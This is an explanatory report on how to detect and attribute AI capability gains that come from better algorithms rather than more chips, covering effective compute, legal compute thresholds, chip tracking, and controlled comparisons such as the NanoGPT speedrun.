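# Detecting AI capability jumps that come from software while the hardware stays the same

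## How capability can rise while the chips stay the same

An AI system can become more capable without more or better chips. Its developer may find a training method that gets more out of every calculation, train an existing model further, give it longer to work on each question, or connect it to better tools. A *software gain* is a rise in capability that more or better chips do not explain.

Software gains make AI harder to oversee because much of that oversight is based on hardware. Some laws impose duties on a developer once a training run passes a set number of calculations, and proposals for international agreements often rely on tracking chips. Better software can make models more capable without increasing the number of calculations or chips. Evidence of the gain then has to come from tests of the models, experiments, or developers' records.

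Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote on December 4, 2026 that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent rise in AI capability, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

### How developers build and run a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In *pretraining*, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been specifically trained to be useful.

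*Post-training* covers everything developers do to the weights after pretraining. They may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining loss, the usual measure of pretraining, does not capture any of this. It is the base model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

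Developers can also train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", which is called *distillation*. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the teacher's training budget. That 3 percent excludes the training of the teacher itself, so the full saving is smaller than it appears. Distillation alone cannot produce a model better than the best existing one, because it needs a teacher to copy.

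Running a finished model, called *inference*, takes far less hardware than training it. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but then run on a cluster of only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. *Scaffolding* consists of the tools, memory and control code around the model that let it browse the web, run programs and work through a long task as an agent.

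### Why compute became the stand-in for capability

*Training compute* is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that theoretical top speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 20,000 A100s about half a year.

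Compute became the usual proxy for capability because of *scaling laws*, the observed regularity that pretraining loss falls predictably as training compute grows. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on tasks people care about. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler, who favoured compute thresholds as a first filter, acknowledged that the correlations between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk are all imperfect.

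They also advised regulators to count only pretraining. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but it usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, and developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. That advice is much less sound now. OpenAI probably built its reasoning model o1 by further training its earlier GPT-4o, using what Epoch AI estimates was less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. With that training and more time to think, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch AI judges that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed almost nothing.

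### Effective compute

Researchers handle this by splitting progress into two factors. *Algorithmic efficiency* describes how much capability a given amount of compute buys. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines it from the other side, as the compute budget needed to train a model to a given level of performance: the smaller the budget, the higher the efficiency. *Effective compute* is then

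E = C × A

where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year, in which A equals 1.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold growth in A per year, within a very wide range. At that rate, if a model needed 10^26 FLOP in the reference year, an equally good model would need 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, one year later. After two years, A would be 36 and the requirement would be about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who still uses 10^26 FLOP after one year would have an effective compute of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, as though it had six times the chips.

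The compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) multiplied this growth by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. The paper acknowledged that the efficiency gain might not be typical of AI as a whole.

The value of A depends on the size of the experiment. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, beats an older design called the LSTM by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16, in results that Epoch AI discusses. An innovation that looks minor in a small trial can therefore bring a large gain in a bigger run. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cautions that efficiency gains may make existing capabilities cheaper faster than they make new ones possible, so a rise in A does not guarantee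 the new capabilities that matter most to anyone watching for a jump at the frontier.

### What "fixed hardware" can mean

People use the phrase "the same hardware" for three situations that leave quite different traces.

**The same trained model can be used better.** Its weights and recorded training compute do not change. One way is to let the model think for longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces results for a reasoning model called s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science rose substantially as researchers let it compute for longer on each answer. Another way is to give the model tools. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them. Because A, as defined above, concerns training, E = C × A stays flat, and only a test of the whole system reveals the gain. Longer thinking takes more chip time per answer,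 so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can give fewer such answers. Better scaffolding comes closer to a pure software gain.

**The same chips can run a better training method.** This produces a new model, or a further-trained one, and raises A. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had stood still, better methods alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Leading models actually gained 0.55 units a year.

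The measured efficiency gain from new training methods can depend on how much compute they are tested with. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company that trains a model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one, with new methods, on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the efficiency gain seems to be a little over threefold. But the new methods were used with three times as much compute, and some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose the company instead tries the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP and finds that the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain from software with hardware held constant is then 2.5-fold.

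**A developer can move its existing chips from one use to another.** It divides them between training models, serving users and running research experiments (*R&D compute*). A company with 100,000 chips that raises the share devoted to training from 20 to 60 percent triples C over the same period without buying any chips, so an inspector who counts chips finds no change. Under the formula, this is a gain in compute and should not be credited to software, because A has not changed. Gains from moving chips into experiments are harder to classify, because the experiments may raise A some months later. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, which would let outsiders notice these shifts.

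### Telling a jump from noise

On a plot of model scores against time, a one-off jump lifts the scores to a higher level, after which they climb at the old rate. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate itself. The first surprising model could reflect either, and only later models can show which. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 161 on the company's *capability index*, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. That was 16 points above a model released 134 days earlier. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) convert this gain into a rate of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the company's earlier pace. Either a one-off jump or the start of a trend break could produce that figure.

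Statisticians have a well-developed theory of such problems, called sequential change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a stream of noisy readings that average 0 until the 500th and 0.1 afterwards. The standard deviation is 1 throughout, so nobody could spot the change by eye. For each reading, the detector computes the logarithm of the ratio between the reading's probability if the change has happened and its probability if it hasn't. It adds this to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

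With the threshold at 2, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes the detector quicker, but it then goes off at reading 112, almost 400 readings before anything has happened. No choice of threshold removes both problems. When false alarms must be rare, the shortest average delay anyone can achieve is roughly

delay ≈ |log α| ÷ D

where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms per reading and D measures how strongly an average reading after the change favours "changed" over "unchanged". For a shift in an average, as here, D grows with the square of the shift relative to the noise. Halving the noise cuts the delay to a quarter.

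This is discouraging for AI, where data are scarce. Sixty daily readings take two months to collect, while one company would take years to produce sixty leading models. A doubling in the pace of progress is a much bigger signal than the one in the example, and Ho and colleagues could detect it within two to three months in a simulation that pooled models from many developers. However, their false-alarm rate averaged 38 percent on simulated data with no acceleration.

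Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, on which a one-degree rise is the same change in temperature anywhere. If so, a large jump on one measure may be a small one on another, so anyone reporting a jump has to say which measure they used.

### Finding the cause

Detecting a jump in capability doesn't show what caused it. A sudden rise in scores might come from software, a larger training run, chips moved over from other work, or testers who gave the newer model more time and better tools than the older ones had. In principle, one can measure E by testing the model, obtain C from records, and use the formula to calculate A. In practice this is unreliable, because developers have tended to improve their methods and enlarge their training runs at the same time. Ho and colleagues note that this makes it hard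 to say which of the two produced a given improvement.

Anthropic's safety policy, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, separates two questions. The first is whether the company observes or expects progress at double the rate there would be without significant help from AI. The second is whether the doubling is plausibly due in substantial part to the automation of research, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". Anterola and colleagues suggest checking the inputs. If the trend in training or experimental compute breaks at the same time as the trend in capability, compute could be the explanation. They add, reasonably, that faster progress may call for more safety measures whatever caused it.

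Ruling out hardware can still leave the cause of a jump uncertain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents helping with research. nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be the same speed-up from reasoning, reaching Anthropic about a year later. Both explanations involve better software, but they imply different futures because research that AI speeds up could keep accelerating, while a new training method may give only a one-time boost.

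How well anyone can answer these questions depends on what they can observe, and a regulator can most easily observe hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe inspectors who count chips, install cameras and check a data centre's records of what its chips have been doing. These inspections could give a fair idea of C but very little idea of A, and Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification.

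The developer knows both before outsiders do. It has its own training records and scaling curves, and it can use a model internally before the public hears of it, whereas outsiders usually have to date the model by its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions other material that Anthropic holds but does not publish, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

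An auditor sees only what the developer agrees to show, and may be unable to share it. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain about what it meant overall.

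## What compute thresholds and chip tracking can and cannot see

Several governments have set a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a developer's legal duties begin. A bigger training run may cross the threshold and bring the new model to a regulator's attention, but better software can make a model more capable without crossing it.

### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to monitor chips. According to the Act's preamble, the total includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The European Commission can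 also place a model that falls below the threshold in the same category, for instance because of its benchmark results. Regulators can therefore respond to a pure software gain, but only after someone notices it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in 2026 (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). It applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold. The Act's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models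 from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models that met a threshold of 10^26 operations and whose compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

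President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a US federal threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with fast enough connections between the machines. At full speed, such a cluster could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can administer compute reporting, though nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if a developer had a reason to cheat.

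### Frontier models under 10^26 operations

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, quotes the further remark that many of the models "used considerably less" and reports McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training.

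The number surprised people who follow the subject closely. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had opposed a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was about 100 times below leading models. That would put those models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

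Suppose that one of the Claude models took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is how it would fare under each rule:

| Rule | Line | Model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Over, by a factor of six |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Under |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 and a compute cost above $100 million | Under, unless the developer distilled it from a frontier model |
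| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Under |

A Claude model would also fall below the EU threshold only if its training compute was less than a tenth of Kaplan's upper limit. "Considerably less" could mean that, but it seems unlikely for a frontier model.

California's law may still cover Anthropic. One model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and Anthropic may well have one. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the backslashN thread, points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. His guess for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10^26. Even so, the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold. California's legislators had foreseen dangerous models below the threshold, but they expected them to come from behind the frontier.

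Neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 FLOP threshold is a good way to notice a capability jump. Leading models passed 10^25 FLOP years ago, so another crossing doesn't show whether the new model is unusually capable. The 10^26 threshold doesn't flag models that advanced the frontier with less compute.

Knowing how much compute a model used is much more useful than knowing only that it crossed a threshold, because the amount helps show what caused a gain. If tests show that a new model is clearly better and the developer's records show that it used no more compute than the last one, a bigger training run cannot explain the improvement. Kaplan's disclosure is similarly fairly good evidence that much of Anthropic's recent progress did not depend on ever larger runs, though it is poor evidence of when a jump happened.

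Even honest counts can be hard to compare, because chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with more precise 16-bit numbers. Nesov puts the difference at about twofold on older chips and 4.4-fold on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Two developers could rent the same Rubin chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of four. California's law counts both kinds of operation equally. Nesov earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but he now thinks Anthropic may have used the 16-bit format, with about half as many chips as he had assumed.

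### What the counts leave out

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. A simple total therefore covered most of what the developer had done. Developers now use a good deal of compute that the usual total, pretraining plus post-training, leaves out.

Distillation is the clearest case, because rules typically count the compute used to train the student but not the compute used to train and run the teacher. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger model called Behemoth. If a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 2 × 10^25, the student would be at a fifth of California's threshold, although it gets much of its ability from a run twice the size of that threshold. But if rules added the teacher's compute to the student's,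 even a tiny student that runs on a phone would count as a frontier model. The New York legislature's condition that the distillation itself must cost over $5 million was a sensible attempt to deal with this.

Synthetic data raises a similar question about which compute to count. Microsoft's phi-4 learned largely from text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and generating that text accounted for about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute budget. Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme example. The EU total includes compute used to generate synthetic data, while the Biden order's did not. Newer practices are harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used other models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also have models check, filter and expand their training data.

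The usual compute totals entirely exclude the compute used to build reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI's researchers gave much of the credit for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad to a reward model and a "universal verifier". The totals also exclude anything that happens after training, such as longer thinking on each question or the tools that turn an ordinary Claude model into the coding agent Claude Code.

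These omissions may hide a capable model from the regulator. They may also make a gain look like it came from software when it came from more compute, because the teacher's compute never appears in the student's record. This affects how to interpret Kaplan's figure, since the clarification that backslashN reports mentions post-training and reinforcement learning but not teachers or synthetic data. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have benefited from distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If he is right, part of the smaller models' apparent efficiency comes from compute that Anthropic used elsewhere.

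A regulator could try to count all the compute, but the total would still treat every operation as equal, even though reasoning training has recently added much more capability per operation than pretraining. Reasoning compute was also growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wrote, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. They argue that governments could keep thresholds useful by revising them regularly if only pretraining were improving. But nobody has a good model of how the different kinds of compute combine. For instance, the value of reasoning training may depend on the quality of the base model and the reward model.

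### What chip tracking adds

Thresholds also depend on developers to report their own compute totals. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US or the UK had set up an independent technical way to check whether those totals are accurate or whether a developer had left out a run. Chip tracking could provide part of that check.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and, if the chips can report their location, where it is. Export licences give a government information about a sale before it happens. US controls on chips for China use performance limits to set which chips need a licence, but the controls alone do not let officials confirm how a buyer uses a chip or catch a resale through a third country.

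Cloud companies know more about how chips are used. For billing and maintenance, they record which chips a customer rented, for how many hours, and how much network capacity and power the job used. Researchers have trained classifiers that identify AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. They did so in a cooperative setting, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster even if its owner does not cooperate, but a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way as a training run.

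Counters on the chips would be the most direct source of data. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfer, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

With records like these, an inspector could at least calculate an upper limit on training compute. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a company with 1,000 of them could do no more than about 8 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, however it arranged the work. Any claim to have used 10^26 operations to train a model on those chips in that time would be false.

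Chip tracking can put a ceiling on how much compute a company has, but that ceiling would not change if the company discovered a training method that was twice as efficient. The electricity bill and the chip-hours could be identical before and after. If the company let an existing model use more compute on each answer, the records might show more inference, but they would also show more inference if the model had become more popular. Chip tracking is best at revealing when a company moves chips from serving users to training, which helps mainly by ruling out software as the only explanation for a capability jump.

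Spending figures have the same weakness on a larger scale. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Those totals show that Anthropic is a major developer, but not how much of the money went into serving customers, experiments or training. Someone who saw only the totals would have had little reason to suspect that most of that year's models were under 10^26.

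### The argument over thresholds as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against thresholds on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two before. Better data and post-training can stand in for compute, and scaling laws predict pretraining loss far more reliably than they predict what a model can do. She also criticized governments for giving little scientific justification for the numbers they chose. If they insisted on thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to move over time and to be only one part of a broader measure of risk.

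Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler favoured using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. What the developer had to do would depend on the results of that closer look. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues take a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). Epoch AI and Google DeepMind also see filtering as the best remaining use of compute as a measure, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers who spend the most.

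Using compute thresholds as a filter answers some of Hooker's objections well. It does not matter much that two models with equal compute can differ in risk, since evaluators will test both. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold has to go through some paperwork and testing, but nothing further. A filter also does not need scaling laws to predict specific abilities, because the tests measure them.

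A compute threshold used as a first filter has to flag nearly every model that matters, because nobody examines the models it excludes. Calling it a first filter therefore doesn't answer the objection that a dangerous model may need less compute than the threshold. In 2024, defenders of thresholds could reasonably say that such models would appear well behind the frontier, after evaluators had seen the same abilities in larger models. Kaplan's disclosure considerably weakens that defence, at least for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

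Lowering the threshold, the obvious remedy, has its own drawbacks. Training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. For this reason Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. At 10^26, the EU's presumption would not have applied to most of the Claude models of 2026. Sacks objects to 10^25 because it could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest companies. He has a point about the burden, but his argument that the threshold is 100 times too low looks much weaker now. A developer with mediocre methods can use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train an unremarkable model while Anthropic uses the same amount to advance the frontier, and no single compute threshold will separate the two.

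Filtering by company avoids some of this difficulty. Once a developer is large enough, regulators can look at all its models, including those trained with little compute. SB 53's revenue threshold partly does this, but only for companies that also have a model above 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California in November 2026, announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A company filter would still miss a small developer with an unusually good method,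 and someone would still have to test the models to detect a jump in capability.

### Whether research into better algorithms leaves a hardware trace

Regulators could perhaps watch for the research that leads to better training methods instead of its results, because that research depends on experiments run on chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) investigates how much hardware these experiments need.

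He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, or into the earlier models they were based on. For each one, he went back to the original paper and added up the compute for every model the researchers trained, including side experiments. He also recorded how fast their hardware was. An innovation can require little total compute but a lot of hardware. For example, testing a way to spread a training run over many chips may take only a few seconds of calculation but require thousands of chips.

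Most of the totals are far below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. The threshold is about 2.5 million times higher. FlashAttention, a widely used method for running Transformers faster, took about 6 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they did the same mathematics faster and researchers could show that they worked without training a whole model.

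Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible if governments had imposed strict compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. In one respect these figures overstate how well caps would work, since researchers under a cap could economise or run their chips for longer.

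There are also reasons to think he underestimated the compute. Published papers rarely describe the failed experiments that came before the successful ones. Many cover only a method's first demonstration, but a company will want to see the method work at a larger scale before spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The sample also excludes the secret methods of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as post-training, the source of much recent progress. Frontier research may therefore be much more visible than a paper about eight chips suggests.

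The compute needed to develop innovations is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Both grew faster than the price of computing fell, so cheaper computing alone doesn't explain the increase. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical innovation will need 10^24 operations, and typical hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, which could do the work in 12 days at full speed. An inspector might well notice a cluster of that size, but it would still be 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train frontier models in 2025, and in a large company's data centre it would be one research project among many. The records would show that experiments took place, but not whether any of them succeeded.

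Successful experiments gradually make the hardware rules less effective. Barnett's later study, *The Closing Window*, considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute and gathers AI chips into monitored data centres. As methods improve, developers can reach dangerous capabilities below the limit, so governments have to lower it and find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. The compute needed for a given capability falls by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years, and at the fastest rate in about seven months. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to reach dangerous capabilities, this monitoring would become hopeless. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn a method.

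Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well as on hardware. Inspectors might track the fairly small group of people who can advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. This would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett also wants governments to require developers to report their models' capabilities as well as their chip stocks, because a company could otherwise train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

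## Controlled comparisons that hold compute nearly constant

Researchers can show a software gain most directly by giving an old method and a new one the same compute and comparing the results, or by measuring how much compute each needs to reach the same target. Better chips cannot explain a difference found either way. It is hard to keep everything else equal, though, and harder still to know what a small public experiment implies about a company's largest training run.

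### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has about 124 million weights, like the smallest version of GPT-2, and must reach a pretraining loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Contestants may change almost anything except the data. The rules, which Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* reproduces, also require enough repeat runs to make a lucky result very unlikely.

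The starting code, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and others, took 45 minutes in May 2024. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut this to 1.43 minutes over 77 records, a 31-fold speed-up, according to a review by METR (2026). BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an AI system built by the company Recursive lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds in June 2026, though Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. With either figure, the same eight chips now do the job about 35 times faster than in 2024.

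Hans Gundlach, an MIT researcher, estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that nearly all of this gain came from needing fewer operations. Running the operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

The 31-fold figure overstates how much the field improved in those two years, because the starting code reproduced a model from 2019. Most of the first 20 records imported or adapted ideas that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and 1.6 to ideas invented in the speedrun. One contributor cut the time by 30 percent mainly by switching to a newly released software library.

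A record from May 2026 shows how contestants isolate a gain. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes working with two classmates on a version that took 80.4 seconds on their machine. Stopping the training 30 steps early reduced the time to 78.8 seconds, but the loss rose to 3.283 and missed the target. They then changed the model's attention mechanism, which lets each word draw on the words before it. The mechanism's output partly repeats information the model already has about the current word, and the change lets the model learn how much of that repetition to subtract. With this change, the shorter run took 79.8 seconds and met the target.

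The team ran each version ten times because the loss varied by about 0.0014 between runs. Differences between machines were a larger problem. On a rented machine with eight H100s, the previous record's code ran about 5 percent slower than its official time, and the team was trying to measure an improvement of under 1 percent. A small software gain is therefore credible only if both versions run on the same machine, even when the chips are nominally identical.

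Other contests fix the compute and let the result vary. In one, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports lowering the loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte of text. The drop is less than 3 percent, but the older method would have needed about 1.3 times as long to match it, so small differences in loss can correspond to substantial savings in compute.

The target can also be a benchmark score. Karpathy's nanochat project measures the time to match GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), said this took 3.04 hours on eight H100s in January 2026 and cost about $73, compared with $43,000 for the original in 2019. The following month, a new version took 2.76 hours on the same kind of hardware, according to documentation on Mintlify. The 600-fold fall in cost since 2019, however, also reflects a change in hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic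 progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to tuning the code to the machine and 8 to better data.

The speedrun's rules keep the data fixed, so it cannot test the value of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining old and new training recipes with old and new data at a fixed amount of compute. The old data contained only web pages with enough votes on Reddit, while the new data came from a far larger, much more carefully filtered crawl. Better data explained most of the improvement, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered little.

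It is also unclear how many speedrun methods would work for larger models, though some evidence is encouraging. Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, scaled up the October 2024 version to 1.5 billion weights. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code. That 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the speedrun's own gain, as its time had fallen by a factor of about 3.5. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, later adopted Muon, a method for updating the weights that Jordan and others had introduced in the speedrun.

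But Jordan agrees that some of the tricks probably won't scale. The speedrun could also rule out methods that might do well in a real training run, which lasts far longer. djdumpling found that several promising methods failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the whole speedrun is shorter than that.

The time of the final run also excludes the compute used to find the improvement. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect let two AI agents work on a version of the speedrun in which they could change little besides the optimizer, the rule for updating the weights. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the better agent reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. The two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 runs, whereas one record run on the main track takes about ten chip-minutes.

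### Removing innovations one at a time

Speedrun contestants add improvements on top of one another, which makes it hard to tell what each would have contributed alone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested components individually, using experiments called *ablations*. They took a small Transformer with modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

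Combining the improvements saved less compute than their separate savings would suggest. If those savings multiplied, the modern Transformer would have needed 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The actual saving was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains in published papers is therefore likely to overestimate a company's progress.

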